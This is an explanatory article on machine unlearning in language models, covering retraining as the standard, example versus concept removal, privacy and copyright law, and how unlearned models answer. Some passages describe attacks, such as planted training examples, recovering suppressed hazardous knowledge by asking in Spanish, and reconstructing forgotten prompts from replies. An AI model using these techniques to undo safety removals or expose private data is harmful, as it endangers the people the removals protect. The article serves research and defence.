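# Making a language model behave as if it had never seen certain data: what the goal means and how to check it

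## Background: training data, removal requests and retraining

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer affects it. Researchers usually aim for a model that behaves as if it had never seen that data, and they usually judge the result against a second model trained from scratch without it. The idea was named in 2015, in work on malware detectors, spam filters and recommendation engines. Researchers began applying it to large language models around 2022. These models are trained on trillions of words, and training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

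### How training text becomes weights

A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly draws a small batch of text, computes how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. This lowers the loss, −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. A low loss on a text means that the model predicts the text well.

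Developers run this process in stages. Pretraining uses a very large general collection of text, much of it from the web, and teaches the model language and most of its factual knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more selective collection, such as questions with good answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists the full sequence for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI: pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer documents, fine-tuning on worked examples, training on preferred answers and reinforcement learning. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 45 billion tokens for everything after mid-training, a ratio of about 130 to one.

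An operator can delete one row of a database without touching the rest, but a model's weights do not store each training text separately. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, trace the difficulty to the way training works. Each update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced, so a text indirectly affects every update that follows it. Subtracting the text's own updates afterwards does not help much, because the later updates would also have been different without it. Training also draws its batches in random order, and there is no efficient way to calculate a single example's effect on the finished weights. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe individual facts as entangled with other learned material across many weights, so a change aimed at one fact can damage unrelated ones.

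### Who asks for removal

Privacy was the first reason for trying to remove data from trained models. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used, but researchers had already trained thousands of models on the collection. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine learning researchers often take that right to cover trained models as well as stored records, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) caution in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still very much open to debate.

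Copyright holders, by contrast, complain that developers trained on their work without permission. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) cites the lawsuits *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta* among the pressures behind current research. Developers themselves often want dangerous knowledge removed, for example so that a model cannot help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network.

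These requests require different kinds of evidence. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) separates access revocation, where someone takes back data, from model correction, where a developer repairs a fault. A person who revokes access may be entitled to proof that the data's influence is gone, while a developer correcting a fault often needs only a model that is safe enough in practice. The relevant data is also easier to identify for revocation than for correction, since a Biobank participant has a definite record but nobody can list every passage in trillions of tokens that bears on making a weapon.

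### One fictitious author

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, covering details such as birthplace, parents' professions and books. They then fine-tuned language models on the resulting 4,000 pairs. Suppose a removal request names one of these invented authors.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
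|---|---|---|
| Forget set | The training examples that the request names | The 20 pairs about this author |
| Retain set | All the other training data | The 3,980 pairs about the other 199 authors, and the whole of the pretraining text |
| Original model | The model trained on everything | The model fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs |
| Unlearned model | What an unlearning method makes out of the original model | The same fine-tuned model, after the method has altered its weights |
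| Retrained model | A model trained from the start on the retain set only | A model with the same pretraining, fine-tuned on the 3,980 pairs |

Because the author is invented, the pretraining text contains nothing about them, and anyone can produce the retrained model by repeating a short fine-tuning run. A real novelist would appear in reviews, interviews, library catalogues and other people's essays, nearly all of which would be in the pretraining text. Producing the retrained model would then require repeating pretraining and every stage after it.

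### Where the goal came from

Methods for removing single examples from a simple statistical model are older than the term "machine unlearning". Bogen and colleagues point to work on "decremental learning" from more than two decades ago. Cao and Yang introduced the term and the broader goal in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They wanted computer systems to remove data and undo its effects so that later operations run "as if the data had never existed". One motive was privacy. Another was security, since attackers can plant false examples in the training data of a malware detector. A third was annoyance at unwanted recommendations. After a colleague lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the colleague kept receiving news about the show even though he had deleted the search.

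Cao and Yang judged an unlearning method by its speed and its completeness, which they measured as the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained system give the same prediction. The prediction does not have to be correct, so a mistake that both systems make counts as agreement. Researchers have compared unlearned models with retrained ones ever since.

Their own method worked because many learning systems of the time relied on sums. For example, a malware detector might have 100 malicious programs in its training data, 40 of which have some telltale feature. It stores the two counts and estimates the feature's frequency as 40/100. To remove one malicious program that has the feature, the operator subtracts one from each count and gets 39/99, exactly the figure that retraining would give. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, without one polluted sample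 took more than a day, while the subtraction took less than a second.

Language models cannot be reduced to a short list of counts. Cao and Yang saw that when an algorithm learns in successive steps, removing an example that changes one step may change all the later steps too. They proposed subtracting the example's contribution from the final state and then running the algorithm until it settled again. Bourtoule and colleagues replied that this keeps the result within a known distance of what retraining would give only for models that learn in few steps, and deep neural networks, which include language models, take a great many.

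### Why retraining is the standard, and what it costs

Unlike every alternative, retraining can be trusted without understanding the model's weights, because a text that was absent from the training data cannot have shaped the result. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore treat retraining as a certificate that a company can give to the person who asked for removal. Retraining also provides a neutral standard for how much to remove, since the model may keep whatever it would have learned from the retain set alone. Bogen and colleagues still put the common label "gold standard" in quotation marks, because retraining deals only with the examples that someone found and removed.

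The obstacle to retraining is its cost. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, including associated stages, took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 specialised processors at once, and that everything after that took about nine more days. Some other models cost far more to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has attributed 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model to hardware and 29 to 49 percent to research staff. A company that retrained a model would not have to repeat much of the research, but it would incur the hardware cost again. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, puts the cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023.

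Retraining costs too much to do for a single deletion request, and requests keep arriving. Liu suggests that companies could collect requests and honour them together at the next scheduled retraining, perhaps once a year, with regulators setting the deadline. This is a serious option for a company that already intends to train a new model from scratch, but the data still influences the deployed model until the new one replaces it.

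Researchers have pursued two approaches that need less computation than full retraining. The first, exact unlearning, must produce models with the same probability distribution as retraining without the forget set. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give different weights. The best-known exact method, SISA, from Bourtoule and colleagues, divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. When a removal request arrives, the operator retrains only the model whose shard held the example, starting from a copy saved before that example was used.

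SISA did well on simple tasks. On a dataset of shopping records, it handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, the speed-up shrank to 1.36 times and the accuracy loss grew to 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model brought the loss back to about two points. SISA is poorly suited to language models. The data must be sharded before training begins, so the method cannot be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way, and dozens of separate models take a lot of computation to train and a lot of space to store. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, find that it is used mainly in fine-tuning, where some researchers train small add-on components on separate parts of the data and leave the pretrained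 model unchanged. A developer could divide the 200 fictitious authors among such components and retrain only one component to remove an author.

Approximate unlearning does not guarantee a match with the retrained model. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) describe it as further processing the original model, instead of discarding it, to come close to the retrained model with a fraction of the computation. For simpler models, some approximate methods have a proof of how close they get. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all of that work concerns systems that sort inputs into fixed categories, and that it does not carry over directly to models that generate text.

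### The move to language models and the main families of method

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, were by their own account the first to make a language model unlearn specific passages of text. They worked with models of up to 2.7 billion weights and passages of 200 tokens, and a few updates were enough. Retraining a model for comparison would have taken too much compute, so they counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced and predicted it no better than it did, on average, text it had never trained on. This test takes little compute, but it compares different passages in one model, whereas Cao and Yang compared two models on the same input. A passage made of stock legal phrases would be easy to predict even for a model that had never trained on it, so pushing its predictability below the average for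 unseen text would make it less predictable than retraining would.

Jang and colleagues used the simplest family of methods, gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. It computes the same update as ordinary training but applies it in the opposite direction, so the answers about the fictitious author become less probable. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call gradient ascent notoriously unstable at scale and note that it often harms unrelated abilities. Many later versions therefore mix in ordinary training on retained data.

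Preference-style losses are adapted from a training stage in which developers show a model a better and a worse answer. Negative preference optimization, the standard example, treats the forget-set text as the worse answer and has no better answer to pair with it. It compares the probability the model gives that text with the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives it. As the model's probability falls, the method pushes it down less strongly, which slows the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause.

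Other methods change representations, the numbers a model computes from an input before it produces any output. They steer or scramble these numbers when the input concerns the unwanted subject, which makes the model's answers vague or incoherent. Developers can also train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions on that subject. This changes how the model answers but is not meant to make its weights resemble those of a retrained model.

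Filters don't change the model's weights. One program screens the user's question before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer before it reaches the user. Qiu and colleagues count interventions on inputs and outputs as a form of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for methods that aim to match a retrained model, and would describe most of the techniques above as suppression, editing or refusal. The disagreement matters in practice, particularly for filters, because a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has probably had to learn from such pictures. Bogen and colleagues observe that a company could remove the character from its model entirely and still have it elsewhere in the system.

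## Deciding what the model should never have seen

A request to make a model forget Stephen King leaves unclear which training texts should be removed. Yoon and colleagues point out that it could cover facts about King's life, his books, quotations from them, or other people's discussion of the film adaptations. Each reading leaves a different retain set and therefore a different retrained model to compare with, and an unlearned model cannot match them all. For example, a model retrained without King's novels would still have been trained on reviews that summarise the plots, while a model retrained without any text that mentions him would probably also be worse at answering questions about horror films.

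The invented author in TOFU avoids this problem, but few real requests come with a complete list of the relevant texts.

### Removing examples or removing a concept

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different goals. Suppose D is all the training data, S is the forget set and A is the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model. Example removal, which they call "untraining", aims for a model that is statistically indistinguishable from A(D∖S), the model retrained without the forget set. Concept removal, for which they would reserve the word "unlearning", aims for a model indistinguishable from A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every training example of a subject or behaviour. The person requesting concept removal still supplies only S, a sample of S_full, and the method has to extend the removal to the rest.

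They illustrate the difference with a training set of many circles and few stars. The forget set is two circles and one star. After perfect example removal, the model still recognises the two circles, because it learned about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect concept removal, it recognises neither circles nor stars. In practice, the two goals coincide only when the forget set contains every example of the concept.

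A forget set that is only a sample does not determine which concept to remove. Ten passages about a haunted hotel from one of King's novels are a sample of King's prose, but equally of ghost stories, horror fiction and writing about hotels. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their definition of concept removal a sketch. Whoever sets the goal has to specify the concept in some other way, such as describing it in words or listing nearby material that the model should keep. The definition also applies only to concepts that come from an identifiable part of the training data. A general ability such as detecting edges in pictures may draw on so many different examples that no natural S_full exists.

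Someone who confuses the two goals may think a method is broken when it is doing what its designers intended. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2024) on corrupted training data. Methods built for example removal failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples, because the rest still influenced the model. A developer who has found only half of an attacker's planted examples needs concept removal, and a good score on example removal is weak evidence that a method can achieve it.

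### How much a single example contributes

The memorisation score, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from Feldman (2020), measures how much a model's success on an example depends on having trained on it:

mem(x) = Pr[correct on x, with x in the training data] − Pr[correct on x, with x left out]

Each probability is an average over many training runs.

In an invented example, 40 documents mention a novelist's birthplace, and models trained on all of them name it correctly 95 percent of the time. Leaving out one document might reduce this to 90 percent, so that document scores 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. If only one document mentioned the birthplace, leaving it out might reduce the figure to 2 percent, for a score of 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. Leaving out all 40 documents together would also cause a drop of about 0.93, even though each scores only 0.05 alone. A low score therefore means that removing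 that one document won't make the model lose the fact, though removing it along with others might.

Example removal takes away only what the model would not have learned without the forget set. If someone asks to remove one of the 40 documents, a model retrained without it will still give the birthplace, and an unlearned model should too. When every example in the forget set has a very low score and the examples together have little effect, the original model is already close to the retrained one and should be left unchanged. Concept removal based on the same forget set would require a large change.

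High scores tend to belong to unusual examples. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model will give that label only if it trained on that photograph. A private person's address that appears on one web page is a similar case in text. Examples also affect a model's answers to other questions, which is called cross-influence. If a forget set has a lot of cross-influence, correctly removing the set will make the model worse on other material, so some loss of ability elsewhere does not prove that a method has failed.

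### What a retrained model can still produce

Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A developer could delete every text that contains the number and retrain, and the new model might still generate it, because it has learned from other texts what phone numbers look like. A model would rarely generate a particular ten-digit number by chance, but this becomes more likely if the prompt supplies most of the digits or if the numbers of the owner's coworkers follow the same pattern.

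Their second case is CommonCanvas, a real model that generates images from text and was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, some of them from places like Disney World. The prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces an image that a court could find substantially similar to the character. CommonCanvas is in effect a model retrained without the copyrighted pictures, so it meets the standard for example removal, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted the character removed.

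Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested the same possibility on text by retraining. They trained models of four sizes, the largest with 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the training data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test. The new model still completed as many as 40 percent of the deleted sequences word for word.

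Near-copies in the training data are most of the explanation. Liu and colleagues searched the data for text similar to a few randomly chosen survivors and found a near-copy of each. One survivor came from a genealogy site that uses the same paragraph on its pages about different surnames, so deleting one page leaves the wording on others. They found no survivor that the model seemed to have composed creatively.

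The 40 percent figure applies to text that a model had already memorised, and such text is often formulaic. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design on another model, OLMo-2-1B, many of the memorised documents were software licences and other boilerplate. The figure would probably be much lower for private letters. Even so, the experiment shows that exact reproduction doesn't prove a particular document was in the training data. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reached a similar result without retraining. A model seemed to have memorised certain sequences after a single exposure, but a copy saved before that exposure could already produce some of them.

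### Copies, paraphrases and generated text

A developer who wants a text gone must decide how similar another text has to be before it is deleted too. The strictest rule that Liu and colleagues tried was to delete any 50-token stretch of training data that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorised sequence. After retraining, the model could still complete only about 1 percent of the memorised sequences, and these were mostly patterns that any model could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. But the rule also deleted about 31 percent of all training tokens, compared with 0.05 percent for exact deletion. A single request would remove far less text than this experiment, which targeted more than a hundred thousand sequences at once. The developer would still have to weigh the copies that a narrow rule leaves behind against the unrelated text that a broad rule deletes.

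No matching length is safe against someone who deliberately hides a text. Liu and colleagues took passages published too recently for the models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article and a post about Google's Willow quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In one variant, they replaced about half the tokens at random. After fine-tuning on such versions of one passage, a model with only half a billion weights could complete the original word for word. People do milder damage of the same kind to ordinary text when they excerpt it, misspell it or transcribe it without punctuation.

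Paraphrases share even fewer strings with the original. The way training text presents a fact also affects how easily a method can remove it later. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, giving some models one wording of each fact and others several paraphrases. They then tried to remove some of the facts, using either gradient ascent or a method that subtracts the weight changes caused by extra training on the unwanted facts. They judged success by how much of the target knowledge disappeared relative to the knowledge they wanted to keep. Models trained on several paraphrases did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons. However, the researchers knew which facts to target and did not have to find the paraphrases in trillions of tokens, so paraphrases can still make a removal request harder to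 carry out.

Facts were much harder to separate when they shared a passage. One training passage, for example, describes Richard Perry, an airline pilot born in Maryland in 1956, and his wife, children and parents. When Wu and colleagues tried to remove one fact from such a passage and keep the others, the model usually lost both at about the same rate. When they instead tried to remove everything about 12 people, removal was more selective in all 18 comparisons. They did not compare their results with a retrained model, so the experiment measures whether facts were suppressed, not whether the data's influence was removed. It still gives a practical reason to define a forget set by whole documents when the purpose allows it. Whole documents would be too broad if, for example, the subject of a biography wanted only the family details removed and not the account of a public career.

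Text written by other models can pass on data that a model was never directly trained on. Suppose a company trains a model on a novel, has that model write summaries and practice questions, and trains a second model on them. The second model's training data doesn't include the novel, so example removal has nothing to delete, yet some of what the second model learned came from the novel. The usual reason for trusting retraining, that a text absent from the training data cannot have shaped the result, therefore doesn't always hold. Cao and Yang's original aim, quoted by Triantafillou and colleagues, was to forget data "and their lineages", which would include the summaries. To meet that aim, a company would need records of which model wrote which training text and what that model was trained on.

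### Requests that do not match what the model learned

People asking for removal usually cannot see the training data, so they have to guess which facts the model learned. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when those guesses are wrong. For each of 20 invented TOFU authors, they used 15 question-and-answer pairs: five that the model had learned and the request named, five that the model had learned but the request left out, and five that the request named but the model had never seen. They then applied gradient ascent for 60 steps and measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answers.

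| Facts tested | Before | After a request that omitted some learned facts | After a request that also named never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and named in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other invented authors, to be kept | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The model forgot the omitted facts about the 20 authors barely more than it forgot facts about authors nobody had asked to remove. The method damaged the model generally, and its targeted effect did not spread from the named facts to other facts about the same person. Adding facts the model had never learned made the general damage much worse and barely increased how much it forgot the named facts.

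Retraining would handle the second mistake. Removing a text from a collection that never contained it changes nothing, so the correct result is the original model. The damage comes from gradient ascent, a crude method that raises the model's loss on whatever examples it receives, and other methods may do better. Incomplete requests are a more fundamental problem, because even retraining without the named facts would leave the omitted ones in the model.

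Kim and colleagues propose building the forget set by prompting the model for information about a person, following up on each answer, and keeping only the claims that the model repeats consistently. This can uncover facts that the person did not know to mention. But, as they acknowledge, it shows what the model will output and not which training documents the information came from. A false claim also stays on the list if the model repeats it consistently. The list is suitable if the aim is to stop disclosure, but not as a forget set for example removal, because some entries may correspond to no training example.

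### Privacy and the law on deletion

Triantafillou and colleagues classify privacy requests as example removal, which fits a complaint about consent. If a person never agreed to the use of their records, retraining the model without them gives that person what they asked for. Bogen and colleagues add that it may not matter if the model can still infer things about the person, as long as it uses data that others agreed to share.

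Choosing the forget set is still difficult. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's image should cover only portraits, or also family pictures that show other people, or every street scene with the person in the background. Deletion laws tend to have a definite scope, such as the data attached to a user account, but developers rarely organise training data by the person it concerns.

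If the complaint is about what the model reveals, removing the data may not be enough. In another of Bogen and colleagues' examples, a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user then enters the person's address and age, and the model correctly infers that person's health condition. Only suppressing the model's output would prevent this, and a filter might have to store the private information to do so.

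Retraining can also expose people who never asked for their data to be deleted. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) considers an operator who publishes an updated result after each deletion. For some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can then reconstruct nearly all the training data. This holds for any unlearning method, as long as perfect retraining meets the definition of success. For example, suppose a website publishes the exact median salary of its members, and an attacker has signed up with several fake low salaries. Each time the attacker deletes a fake entry, the median moves up towards the next real salary. Matching a retrained model therefore does not guarantee privacy in general, although a company that handles many requests together in one yearly retraining would give an attacker fewer results to compare.

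The law does not clearly require a match with a retrained model either. A deletion request could require a company to erase the stored record, remove its influence from the model, or stop the model from disclosing it. Bogen and colleagues point to precedents for more than one of these. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete them from its underlying storage. Hiding results in this way resembles output suppression. Regulators can also seek the destruction of an entire model built on improperly collected data. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. Retraining a model like Olmo 3 from scratch would use up much of that time, although some laws make exceptions where deletion would take disproportionate effort.

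Regulators have been more specific about collecting data than about removing it from models. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines and opened them to public consultation. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* recommends measures for limiting personal data in the training collection. Before collecting, a company could exclude certain categories of data and websites that clearly oppose scraping. Afterwards it could filter the data, replace names with pseudonyms or substitute synthetic text. These steps reduce the amount of data that someone might later ask to have removed, but they don't address models already trained on it, to which Article 17 may or may not apply. A company that promises "deletion" should therefore state which of the three things it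 means.

### Copyright and dangerous knowledge

Triantafillou and colleagues classify removing specified copyrighted passages as example removal and removing an artist's style as concept removal. The right standard depends on what the copyright holder objects to. Someone who objects to the unlicensed use of a book in training is complaining about particular copies, so a model retrained without those copies is a reasonable standard.

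Yoon and colleagues describe a case that requires comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. A developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions generated by another model. Making the model fail on those same problems would hide the use of the data, but the model would still be better at mathematics in general. Comparing it with the retrained model would reveal this benefit, because if the retrained model cannot solve such problems, the unlearned model should not be able to either.

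Retraining is much less suited to a complaint about outputs. United States copyright law protects the expression in a work, not its facts or ideas, and courts have no formula for deciding whether an output is substantially similar to that expression. Bogen and colleagues argue that removing training examples may fail to prevent infringement and may also prevent lawful uses such as parody or criticism. The CommonCanvas model, for example, can draw Mickey Mouse without having trained on the unlicensed pictures. A developer who tried to make the forget set broad enough to eliminate Spiderman could end up deleting comic books, spiders and anything red and blue. For a complaint about outputs, it makes more sense to examine what the whole system produces, including its filters.

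A developer might also use retraining as evidence in court. If a model trained without an artist's work still produced a similar picture, the developer could say that the artist's work had not caused the resemblance. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because copies and derivative works may remain in the training data. They also doubt the reverse argument, in which the artist points to a difference between the two models' outputs, because two models trained on identical data can produce different pictures from the same prompt.

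The case against retraining is stronger for dangerous knowledge. Some items are harmful enough in themselves to remove, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But Bogen and colleagues note that a model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry. A model retrained without any text on chemical weapons could still do this, even though it would perfectly meet the retraining standard. Deleting school chemistry as well would ruin the model for students and for most scientific work. Users can also paste the missing information into a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as though it had never been removed.

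Triantafillou and colleagues observe that researchers often work with models whose training data they cannot inspect, and that the texts they use as a forget set may never have been in it. If none of them were, training without them is the same as training on all the data, so example removal would require no change to the model, even if it can explain how to make a weapon. Concept removal avoids this absurd result, but it relies on an S_full that nobody can list.

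Yoon and colleagues would judge safety work against a stated policy instead of a retrained model. The developer would have to decide, for example, whether the model should refuse only step-by-step instructions for a weapon or also answer fewer questions about the surrounding chemistry. The goal could then be tested without access to the training data. The drawback is that suppressed knowledge is still in the weights and further training may bring it back, whereas a model never trained on the dangerous material has no such knowledge to recover. A company that publishes its weights cannot control what others do with them, so it has a good reason to keep hazardous documents out of the training data from the start, even though their absence does not prove that the finished model is safe.

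## How a model that never saw the data would answer

Choosing a forget set determines what the model should lose, but not how it should answer questions about the missing material. For example, suppose the forget set gives Brussels as the birthplace of Evelyn Desmet, one of TOFU's invented authors, and a user asks the unlearned model where she was born. The model could reply in five ways.

| Reply | Example | Could a model that never saw the author give it? |
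|---|---|---|
| True answer | "Brussels" | Sometimes, as a guess from the surname |
| Plausible wrong answer | "Ghent" | Yes, if its training taught it always to supply an answer |
| Admitted ignorance | "I don't know of an author by that name" | Yes, if its developers trained it to say so about unfamiliar names |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss this person" | Only if it says the same about comparable people |
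| Gibberish | A row of repeated symbols | No, unless something else is wrong with it |

### Guesses, inventions and admitted ignorance

Desmet is a common surname in Belgium, so a model might guess Brussels without having read anything about this author. An occasional correct answer is therefore compatible with perfect unlearning. A model that gives the correct answer less often than the retrained model has over-forgotten, and a score called PrivLeak measures this fault. Similarly, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* that if a model always ranks the true answer to a multiple-choice question last, anyone who notices the pattern can work out the answer.

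Whether the model invents a birthplace or says it doesn't know depends mostly on how its developers trained it to handle unknown names. In ordinary text, a place or a date follows the words "Evelyn Desmet was born in", so a model with only pretraining will supply one. During fine-tuning, developers usually train the model to say when it doesn't know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) traced part of this behavior to an internal signal for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The signal was already present in the pretrained version, and the chat version relied on it when declining to answer. Turning the signal up made the chat model decline almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. Removing the signal from the weights made the model decline far less often. Two models that both lack any data on Desmet can therefore answer differently.

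In the TOFU example, the retrained model has just been fine-tuned on 3,980 examples of answering questions about obscure authors, so it will probably invent a birthplace. A commercial chat model, retrained from scratch and then trained to decline when unsure, would be more likely to reply that it does not know her.

If retraining a model is too expensive, asking the original model about names it has never seen could give a rough idea of the right reply. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of whether models abstain when they should, produces such names by combining fragments of real names and terms into plausible new ones and discarding any that appear in a web-scale collection of text. If the original model usually answers "I don't know" about invented authors, the unlearned model should usually do the same for Desmet. This comparison would not work for a real novelist whose reviews stay in the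 retain set.

### Replies that reveal a removal

Refusals and gibberish stand out because a model that never saw Desmet would have no reason to treat her differently from any other author it had not heard of. If it invents birthplaces for a dozen made-up authors but refuses to discuss Desmet, the user can infer that someone intervened. Gibberish is even more conspicuous. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used negative preference optimization to remove hazardous biology from a model, then asked it how one bacterial secretion system differs from similar ones. It replied with meaningless repeated characters. It still revealed the knowledge when asked in Spanish, so the gibberish in English did not show that the knowledge had been thoroughly removed.

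A refusal can itself disclose private information. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, give the example of a clinical assistant whose developer has suppressed the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions about the patient but refuses those about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the link. The researchers tested three unlearning methods on three models and three datasets, including TOFU. An outsider who saw only the models' text replies and did not know what had been removed could identify the subject of the removed data and reconstruct most of the forgotten questions. The usual scores on the forget set did not predict how easily an outsider could do this.

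In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's replies reveal that it has undergone unlearning, even when the questions are unrelated to the removed subject. They removed hazardous knowledge from four models of 7 to 34 billion weights, using either negative preference optimization or RMU, which pushes the model's representations of forget-set text towards a random direction. They then put the same questions to the original and unlearned versions of each model and trained a small classifier to tell their replies apart. Guessing would be right half the time.

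Detection rates varied widely by model and unlearning method, according to Papernotes' summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*. For models unlearned with RMU, the classifier was tested on answers to general exam questions unrelated to the removed material. From text alone, it was right 54 percent of the time for Zephyr-7B, 79 percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 96 percent for Yi-34B, the largest model. For negative preference optimization on Zephyr-7B, it was right at least 99 percent of the time on every kind of question. When it was given the numbers the model computes just before choosing each token, its accuracy on RMU was generally above 90 percent, even on unrelated questions. The classifier had to be trained on both related and unrelated questions, because a version trained only on hazardous-knowledge questions did little better than chance on the general ones.

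These rates show that unlearning changed the models well beyond the removed subject. They do not measure how much the unlearned models differed from retrained ones, because the classifier compared the unlearned models with the originals, and a retrained model would also differ from the original. An outsider would seldom have both versions of a company's model to train a classifier on, and classifiers trained on one model varied in accuracy on others.

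Plausible wrong answers are much harder to spot. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues (2025) made copies of Llama-2 7B unlearn a single question each, checking that the new answer was wrong but plausible and that answers to related questions stayed the same. They then gave GPT-4 five questions with the model's replies and asked which one the model had unlearned. GPT-4 chose correctly 22.5 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. With access to the weights, they identified the question 99 percent of the time by comparing the rest of the model with the small set of add-on weights that the method had trained. A simpler test on the weights, without that comparison, was right about 40 percent of the time at best.

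### Choosing the reply in advance

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization make the forget-set answer less likely without specifying a replacement, which is one reason they produce gibberish. Eldan and Russinovich made an early attempt to supply one in *Who's Harry Potter* (2023). As described in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), they took text about Harry Potter, replaced his name with a generic one such as Jon, and recorded which words the original model then predicted. They then trained the model to make the same predictions when it read the original text. They wanted the model to treat Harry Potter as it would treat any Jon, and so lose the link between Harry and Hogwarts. One known fault was that the resulting model could switch names partway through an answer.

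Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave the method a causal interpretation. Let X be the text so far, Y the next token and E the facts about the person. In the real world E is fixed, and it influences both what people write about the person and what comes next. To remove its influence, they average over the facts that might have been true instead:

p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₑ p(Y | X = x, E = e) · p(E = e)

The "do" means that an intervention sets the text to x, so the text carries no information about which facts are true. The model has learned only the real facts, so the researchers use facts about other people as alternatives. To make the model forget Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian, they replace his name with someone else's, tell the model to use that person's facts, and change the name back in the output. They repeat this with 20 names, average the predictions and train the model to match the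 average.

For real people, more than 90 percent of the averaged version's replies stated that the information was unavailable, although nobody had trained it on such replies. Averaging spreads the probability over many birthplaces, which makes "I don't know" a likelier reply. On TOFU, however, the version that used only one substitute name came closer to the retrained model. The retrained model gave high probability to particular answers, as a model that makes up answers would, while averaging made the predictions too flat. A developer using this method would therefore have to choose between getting "I don't know" replies and matching the retrained model. This conflict may be specific to TOFU, whose fine-tuning encourages answering, and might be much weaker for a model already trained to decline.

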